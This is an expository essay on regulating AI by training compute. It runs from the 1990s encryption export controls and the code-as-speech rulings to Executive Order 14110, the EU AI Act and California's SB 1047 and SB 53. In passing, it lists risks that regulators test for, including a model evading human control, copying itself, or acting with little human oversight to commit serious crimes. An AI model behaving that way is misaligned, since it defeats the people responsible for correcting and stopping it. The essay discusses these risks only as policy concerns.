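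The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court considers what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. For that step, Martin pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the milder test that Richey had used, but in a more demanding form that requires the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". He said national security can outweigh protected speech, but didn't decide whether it did so here. He sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new rules, without striking down any export rule.

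Treating code as speech therefore means that a court must examine the government's reasons for restricting it, but the government can still win. In 2001 another federal appeals court agreed that code was speech yet upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

### How the controls loosened

The government relaxed the rules in steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes in detail. At first it tried to trade easier exports for *key recovery*, a system in which a third party can give the police a spare key.

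- In late 1996 the Commerce Department took over non-military encryption. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length, and 56-bit products without it if they promised to develop it within two years.
- In 1998 the government dropped that promise for 56-bit products, which could go almost anywhere after one review. It also let insurers, health-care organisations and online merchants abroad buy stronger encryption.
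- In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to most non-government users after a technical review, except in seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism. It also eased the rules for publicly available source code.
- In October 2000 it opened exports further to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, where government buyers now got the same treatment as others.

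The government faced several pressures to loosen the controls. Software companies complained that making separate domestic and foreign versions was impractical and that foreign rivals would take their customers. Online shopping gave ordinary people a reason to want encryption. A House bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors by 1999, well over half the chamber, although two committees rewrote it to allow strict controls. The *Bernstein* ruling may have helped, since it came four months before the government announced its largest relaxation. Commercial pressure probably mattered more, because the loosening had begun in 1996, before the ruling, and it allowed exports of finished commercial products, which no appeals court had protected.

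Encryption never left the control lists entirely. Military encryption still counts as a munition. Some commercial products, such as certain network equipment and code-breaking tools, need a government review before export, and sales to some foreign governments need a licence. Publicly available source code is largely exempt, although anyone who publishes non-standard cryptography must notify the government by email.

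### Whether the controls worked

Critics could show that encryption was easy to find abroad. The company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign, and thought the foreign ones were about as good as the American ones. The National Research Council estimated that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet. Major powers also designed their own ciphers, which American export rules couldn't restrict.

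Yet a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released that January, found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign maker. Both findings can be true, because a determined buyer could get a specialised encryption product, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their existing software. American companies made much of that software. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide".

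It qualified that conclusion because few Americans used encryption either, though no law discouraged them. Lack of interest might also explain the low use abroad. But the comparison is imperfect, because a company that sold a single weakened version everywhere also weakened what Americans could buy. On this evidence, the futility claim is right about the major powers but largely wrong about ordinary users and careless targets, who were slower to adopt encryption.

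That delay did harm. The National Research Council describes a break-in at a multinational company's customer-support office in China, in which the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site. The controls also discouraged products that the government had no wish to restrict. Kerberos, a system for verifying computer users' identities, contained a small amount of code for keeping messages secret. To avoid the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities.

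Some of the damage from the export controls continued after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many browsers and websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, so an attacker could force a modern connection to use one. The government's gains from the controls are harder to judge because the value of the messages it continued to read is secret.

### Source code and model weights

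In 2026, EFF invoked the doctrine against an export order on Anthropic's AI models, while accepting that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. Model weights have much in common with encryption software, since both are files that people can copy, publish and run.

Model weights and Snuffle differ most in readability. A programmer can learn how Snuffle works by reading its four pages, but nobody can learn how Llama 3.1 works by reading its 405 billion parameters. In this respect, weights are closer to object code, whose protection *Bernstein* left open, than to the source code that *Junger* protected. A defender of open models could answer that researchers learn a great deal by running and probing published weights, and that releasing them is a normal way to share a result. That is a reasonable argument for some protection, but weaker than Bernstein's, because a training process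 set the numbers and no person chose them to explain an idea. The paper that describes the training method and the source code that carries it out look much more like what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, so a licence requirement for those would raise the full speech claim.

The cost of training a model matters less to the First Amendment argument than to the argument that export controls are futile. One graduate student wrote Snuffle, and a competent programmer abroad could write a comparable program from a textbook, so keeping encryption code at home only made foreign programmers spend some time and effort writing their own. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is too expensive for most developers, even those who know the method, so keeping weights at home denies foreign developers something most of them could not afford to produce. That advantage disappears if one copy of the weights leaks,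 because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on weights also do little against a rival that can afford its own training runs, just as encryption controls did little against major powers, which could always afford to develop their own ciphers.

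## The US reporting order of 2023 and the EU AI Act

American encryption rules required companies to get permission to export products whose keys exceeded a certain length. The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 set thresholds for AI based on the number of operations in a training run, but neither required developers to get permission to train.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents steer industrial production for national defence and demand information from companies. Biden used only the power to demand information. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined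 this as a broadly capable model that could do well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

Companies had to tell the government about:

- training they had under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
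- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Nothing in this list required a company to pass a test. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, a company only had to report the results of any tests it had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

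The order required the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters had to be reported, and to keep the definition up to date. Until it did, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster meant chips in a single data centre with fast links between them. Anyone who acquired or owned such a cluster had to report its location and capacity. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold came to roughly 100,000 of them. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster that size would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. But the order didn't specify how many bits the numbers had to have, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so 50,000 chips might also have qualified.

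For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. At the prices that put a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million to $125 million, a run of 10^23 costs $70,000 to $125,000, which many university laboratories could afford. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations by the company's own account. The usual defence of compute thresholds, that they reach only a few very rich companies, therefore never applied to this part of the order. Its defenders would have to argue that biology is dangerous enough to justify requiring scientists to file reports.

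The order's one bar on doing business concerned cloud computing. Under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules about foreigners who rent American computers. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and stop foreign resellers from offering their services if the resellers refused to report such customers. The customers would still have been free to continue training.

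The penalties were small for companies of this size. Under the Defense Production Act, someone who wilfully refuses to answer such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department proposed permanent rules with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed them. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A later Trump order, number 14409, addresses some of the same dangers by directing agencies to assess how advanced models could be used for cyberattack and defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

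### The European presumption

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024, sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* puts a model in this category if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and offers it in Europe, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The second level covers models with "systemic risk", for which the Act uses a higher compute threshold.

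According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as of July 2026, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider, who has to show that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous.

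Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the notice will often be due while the model is still training. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that wasted much of its compute on an inefficient run and got a mediocre model would have a plausible case. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

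The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must consider criteria including the number of parameters, the training data, and whether the model handles images as well as text (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

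Providers in this group must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also requires them to assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole Union, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also secure the model and the machines that hold it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of large-scale harms includes chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Manipulation and threats to fundamental rights are much vaguer than the other harms, and it's hard to see how a developer would know when it had reduced them enough.

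The Act regulates models on the European market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A university could train a model above 10^25 FLOP, study it and publish the method without notifying anyone, so long as it didn't release the model. The exclusion is much less helpful to a company that plans to sell its model, because the company must give early notice. The exclusion also leaves a safety gap, since a developer could apparently keep a dangerous model for its own research without having to evaluate it under these rules.

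People who adapt someone else's model are mostly outside the second level too. The European Commission treats them as providers only in exceptional cases, and in its guidelines it suggests checking whether the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than a small company would use for fine-tuning.

### Enforcement since August 2026

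These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory owe three times its turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

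The Commission has stronger powers than issuing fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market. Restricting access is the closest the Act comes to a ban, though it applies to offering a model in Europe and does not cover training.

On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the safety questions had gone to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI,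 Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said the copyright requests had gone to about 20 firms, while Mondaq reports more than 30. Such requests are an early step, and the Office can evaluate a model if the answers are inadequate. Neither report says that the Commission has fined anyone.

The number of models above 10^25 is harder to determine. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list, but outsiders have to estimate because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models in April 2025. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. If Virkkunen's ten firms include most of these developers,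 the number of models has grown much faster than the number of companies.

The preamble to the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's abilities and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and must do so when the state of the art requires it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also supported a revision. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review", but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to a revision, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the old number.

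### The case for counting operations

Any law that covers only some AI models needs a way to identify them. Heim and Koessler's case for using compute is largely practical and starts from the fact that a developer can estimate it before training.

Cost also rises with compute, so a threshold exempts developers who can't afford large runs, though a lower one exempts fewer. At the prices used above, 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million to $12.5 million, so the European rule exempts universities and most start-ups but can cover a well-funded young company. France and Germany therefore have a point, and the competition claim is stronger against the European threshold than it was against Biden's general one.

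Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold should let governments see what companies are building and make those companies put serious effort into understanding the risks. They admit that nobody knows how much risk goes with a given number of operations, so a threshold will catch harmless models if it is low and miss dangerous ones if it is high.

They also admit that it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. One reason to lower it is that, as training methods improve, developers can reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute. But it should rise if experience shows that models just above it are safe, or if cheaper chips bring small companies within its scope. They suggest adding other measures, such as tests of ability or the number of users. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI wrote with Heim and published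 in a law journal in 2025, takes the same view and recommends that every threshold come with a way of updating it. It adds that courts could consider compute even without a threshold. A developer that had used an enormous amount might find it harder to convince a judge that it couldn't have foreseen the harm its model did.

Biden's order fits this theory well because it used its compute threshold only to collect information. The European Act goes further, since providers must also reduce risks if they train a model with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold determines which providers must evaluate their models for risks, but how much they must then do depends on what the evaluation finds.

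### What the count leaves out

Two well-known criticisms of compute thresholds appeared in 2024. Sara Hooker's focused on the weak link between compute and risk. Her example of a small model beating a much larger one was Aya 23, which came from her own laboratory at the AI company Cohere. The other was *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which Dean Ball published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that April. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House the following year.

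Ball's most original point is that a compute threshold gives companies another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. By contrast, American banking law imposes stricter rules on banks with more capital, and although this causes problems, companies generally want to grow. Ball also expected smaller developers to soon match the abilities of frontier models with much less compute, and cheaper chips to bring much of the industry above any fixed threshold.

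His evidence was an open model from Cohere that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. That comparison may overstate the reduction in compute, since a small model can train on more text, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size. The incentive argument also gives little weight to the fact that large developers mostly used efficiency gains to train bigger models. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute had grown about fourfold every year since 2010 despite those gains.

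Even so, the next two years supplied better evidence for Ball than he had at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, yet V3 beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. A month later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which it said roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, in mathematics and programming. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a commentator who thought the threshold was failing in both directions, because many models had probably passed it while DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less compute.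 The Commission can designate models below the threshold, a power meant for cases like R1, but it has to notice those models first.

Something similar may have happened with the 10^26 threshold, which California also adopted. If a statement from the 2026 dispute over federal legislation is right, most new Claude models, from one of the leading American developers, fall below it.

Hooker gave more attention to the compute that a model uses after training. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, at two operations per parameter for each token, it would use

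2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^5 ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOP

The compute a model uses to answer a question is tiny compared with its training compute, and neither threshold counts it. But models trained to reason can solve much harder problems when they think for longer, as OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024, two months after Hooker's paper. The same weights can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how much compute their user devotes to each answer. Training compute can't capture that difference, but an evaluation can if the testers let the model think for as long as a determined attacker would.

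Reasoning models also undermine Heim and Koessler's argument for having regulators count only the main training run, which was that later training added little compute, about 14% in the largest case they knew of. The preamble to the EU AI Act says to count every stage, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 as a model that had used about as much compute in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a score for its answers, as in its main run. A rule that counted only the main run would have missed about half of that compute. The legislators made the better choice here, though counting every stage makes the total harder for an outsider to check.

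Distillation gets around even the broader count. Using Llama 3.1 405B to write ten billion tokens of training text for a small model takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train the 405B model. The preamble counts the compute used to write the text but doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that wrote it. The small model may therefore gain much of the large one's ability while staying far below 10^25 FLOP. But someone must train the large model first, and that developer does pass the threshold. A rule aimed at new dangers would still apply when they first appear, but it would do little about their spread a year later.

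Compute is an even worse guide to particular harms. The order's drafters set a separate threshold for biology, which amounted to admitting that the 10^26 threshold was little help in assessing models of DNA. Threats to fundamental rights probably depend less on a model's size than on who uses it and for what, and a mediocre model with a hundred million users may manipulate more people than a far more capable one in a laboratory. For such harms, Heim and Koessler would add the number of users to the test or leave the harm to other laws.

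Replacing compute with direct tests of ability, as some critics propose, would also be difficult. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the models have become so advanced that assessing them is increasingly difficult and takes expertise and time. If regulators had to assess every model to tell whether the law covered it, they would have to examine thousands. A compute threshold is crude, but it is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. The evidence since 2024 favours keeping a threshold but counts heavily against leaving it unchanged for years, as the Commission has done.

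### Whether a duty to report limits mathematics

In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that keeping the threshold at 10^26 would amount to declaring that "any mathematical operations above that level are inherently dangerous". A reporting requirement does not imply this. Travellers must report carrying more than $10,000 into the United States, but that does not mean larger sums are dangerous or prohibited. Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements for frontier amounts of compute, but he objected to using the threshold to trigger heavier regulation.

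Biden's order limited secrecy by requiring companies to disclose plans and test results they might have preferred to keep private. A developer could have argued that the government was compelling it to speak. Courts often allow officials to demand factual information from businesses, but the order ended before any court ruled on its disclosure requirement.

A duty to evaluate is a heavier burden than a duty to report. Evaluation costs money and may delay a release, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market if it isn't satisfied. This limits a commercial product, much as the rules for medicines or aircraft do, and the vague term "systemic risk" gives officials wide discretion. A company with a good model but few lawyers has reason to object. But the Act doesn't stop anyone from publishing a training algorithm, and researchers can run that algorithm at any scale without notifying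 the Commission, provided they don't put the resulting model on the market.

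## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. It became the AI bill most often accused of regulating mathematics. Technology companies lobbied intensely against it. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that it would have set a de facto national standard because there was no federal law. Legislators amended the bill several times before passing it in late August, so some well-known criticisms describe wording that isn't in the final text.

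### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a "covered model", defined as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

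- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

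SB 1047 would have required the developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan before training began. The plan had to describe how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. If the risk was "unreasonable", the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

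SB 1047 also set duties for operators of computing clusters at or above the size set in Biden's order, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it planned to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off.

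### Mathematics and motors

ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". He asked about the 10^26 threshold, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?"

Under the final text, a company could have trained that model, or one a hundred times larger, without asking anyone's permission. It would have needed a safety plan before training, and it could have released the model unless doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to the start-up investor Y Combinator and to Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill required no licence and didn't ban models above a certain size. Horowitz's phrase has some truth in it, because the bill set conditions on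 doing a very large amount of arithmetic, but the bill didn't limit the amount.

In a June 2024 interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's interviewer claimed that a Macintosh G4 of the 1990s had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, called this "a great historical example" (*What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, 2024). A G4 performed about a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The interviewer mistakenly described the threshold as a speed, as ABC News also did, but even a threshold of 10^26 operations per second would have been 10^17 times the G4's speed. The example comes from the American export controls of the 1990s, which limited computers by speed and soon became outdated. It supports Midha's argument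 that fixed numbers age badly, but it doesn't show who the bill would have covered in 2024.

In a letter to Wiener, lawyers for Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill was vague, burdened trade between states and reached beyond California's borders. They did not claim that it regulated mathematics, and they made no separate free-speech argument.

Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, made a more careful version of the mathematics and hardware claims. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he argued that legislators should regulate the applications of a general-purpose technology rather than the technology itself. His example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and whose maker can't control which. Ng wanted laws against particular abuses, such as fake reviews and sexual deepfakes.

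The motor analogy works for harms that depend mostly on how someone uses a model, but less well for the harms SB 1047 defined. A sufficiently capable model might give a bomb-maker expertise he lacks, which a motor can't do, and the model's developer can test for that before release. Making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes, as Andreessen Horowitz replied, but those laws punish the attacker and give the developer little reason to run the test.

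### Students, universities and start-ups

The bill had no exemption for students, universities or start-ups. It defined a "person" to include individuals and companies, so a student who trained a covered model would have had all the duties of a large company. What protected small developers was the pair of conditions on compute and cost. A model had to exceed whichever of these amounts was larger:

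10^26 operations, or $100 million ÷ the price of one operation

At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so SB 1047's cost condition would have set the limit. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite, $100 million would buy about 10^27 operations after six years, and the bill would have applied only to models trained with at least about ten times the compute threshold. Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the limit instead of bringing small developers under the bill.

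Midha had said that the cost condition had the same flaw as the compute threshold, but he was wrong about the effect of falling prices. Andreessen Horowitz also worried that officials could change the threshold as they liked. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute numbers every year, but according to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it couldn't have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation. Midha had a better point when he asked what counted as a training cost. The final text counted only the cost of computing power, which excluded salaries and data, but it didn't specify whether to include failed runs.

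Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted that SB 1047 would "deal a death knell to academic AI". *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but Li worried that universities would cross it if governments gave them much more money. She described the conditions as compute *or* cost, whereas the final text required both, so a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model. The bill could then have covered a private university such as Stanford, but probably not the University of California, because its definition of a person lists only nongovernmental organisations. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen researchers' access, although the cluster depended on later funding.

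It is less clear whether the bill covered start-ups. Wiener said unequivocally in his letter that it didn't, and Andreessen Horowitz answered that several of its own companies had raised well over $100 million to train models. The firm was right that the bill could cover a well-funded start-up. But a start-up's funding has to pay for years of staff, data and experiments, while coverage under the bill depended on the computing cost of a single model.

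The firm's letter also misread the rule for fine-tuning. It said that at least three existing models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, and treated this as evidence that the bill would soon cover many developers. That number applied only to the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. ABC News reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model met the California threshold. The letter also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The final text placed the duties on "developers", a term that didn't include a person who spent $5,000 adapting a covered model.

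Almost no small developer would have had duties under SB 1047. Many might still have been affected, because small companies and university laboratories often build on models that large companies release. If the bill had discouraged Meta from releasing its next Llama model, these developers could not have built on it.

### Liability and open weights

Li argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't predict. Y Combinator's letter, which many start-ups signed, said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The draft at the time required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime.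 Andreessen Horowitz thought officers would still be afraid to swear to something as uncertain as the size of a future risk. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August.

Amendments to SB 1047 also lowered the standard of care. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill required "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. A developer that tested properly and took sensible precautions would not have broken the law merely because a criminal later misused its model.

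Only the state attorney general could sue over these safety duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any covered model, the maximum for a first violation was therefore at least $10 million. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus regretted the August changes and quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. That slightly overstates the change, since an imminent threat was enough for a penalty, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without showing either harm or an imminent threat.

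Wiener argued that all this was narrower than existing law, under which anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims. But the rule it cited concerns purely financial losses, so it would be a poor defence for a developer whose model contributed to deaths.

The objections about open weights had more substance. Li feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would let developers delete programs that other people had downloaded. Wiener said the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz correctly noted that the draft included this limit for modified copies but not for the original model. The final text added the missing words, so the bill would not have required anyone to be able to shut down a downloaded copy.

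Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a July post that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). Meta was the leading American publisher of open weights, so it had a lot to lose. Its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had used less than 40% of the threshold compute, and the bill would not have affected it. For larger models, the supporters' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* explained that a company could publish the weights after running safety tests and reaching a reasonable conclusion about the risk.

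A company can reach that conclusion more easily if it keeps the weights, because it can watch how people use the model, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards. The bill made developers consider what others might do to their models, so the same rule would have burdened an open model more than a closed one of equal ability. The final wording of this duty was also confusing. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy left out most copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, and nearly all fine-tuned copies cost less than that to make. Yet the developer still had to test for the risks of modification.

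LeCun exaggerated, but SB 1047 could have made it illegal to publish a file of model weights. The speech claim against the bill was strongest on this point, but no court considered it because the bill never became law. Supporters would say that an open model deserves stricter treatment if it is harder to control. LeCun's two co-winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both supported the bill. Yoshua Bengio called it "technically sound" in Fortune (2024), and VentureBeat reported that Geoffrey Hinton had backed a letter urging the governor to sign it.

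OpenAI and Google, which both sold closed models, opposed SB 1047 alongside Meta. The bill is therefore a poor example of what Ng suspected, that companies with closed models wanted regulation to hurt their open competitors, much as Andreessen's story about Baptists and bootleggers would predict. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

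### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and rejected the argument that a state had no role. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

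This is the measurement claim. Li and Andreessen Horowitz feared that the bill would cover too many developers, whereas Newsom thought it might cover too few models. Wiener had defended the threshold as "a clear way to exclude" models that existing evidence showed couldn't cause critical harm. But that evidence came from tests of models already on the market, and it couldn't show that small models would stay harmless.

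The cost condition worsened the problem Newsom raised. DeepSeek said V3's main training run cost about $5.6 million. Even if the California agency had lowered the compute threshold far enough to include V3, the $100 million condition would still have exempted it. Any condition that reliably protects small developers also exempts any dangerous model they build.

Newsom's second reason was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is harder to follow, because the bill's duties concerned mass casualties and damage on a huge scale, and a model that most people use for basic tasks might still help one of them make a weapon.

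### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to study the question. In their June 2025 report, they recommended requiring developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to require such disclosure, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
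| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Money condition | Over $100 million of computing for the model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | The company chooses what to put in it |
| Release of a model | Illegal if the risk was unreasonable | Legal once the company publishes a report |
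| Shutdown ability, outside audits, checks by cluster operators | Yes | No |

The law applies to "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Developers above both thresholds must publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks, and a report on each model they release. Those above only the compute threshold publish a shorter report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft included outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis.

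Horowitz's objection barely applies to SB 53, which lets a company train and publish a model of any size. The law does require slightly more than disclosure, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. The law's main weakness as a safety measure is that a company can loosen this obligation by writing a vaguer framework.

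SB 53 dropped the condition that had made SB 1047's limit rise as computing got cheaper. The state's technology department can recommend a new definition but can't adopt one, so small companies may come under the law as computing costs fall. They would have only the lighter duties, and the fines apply only to large developers.

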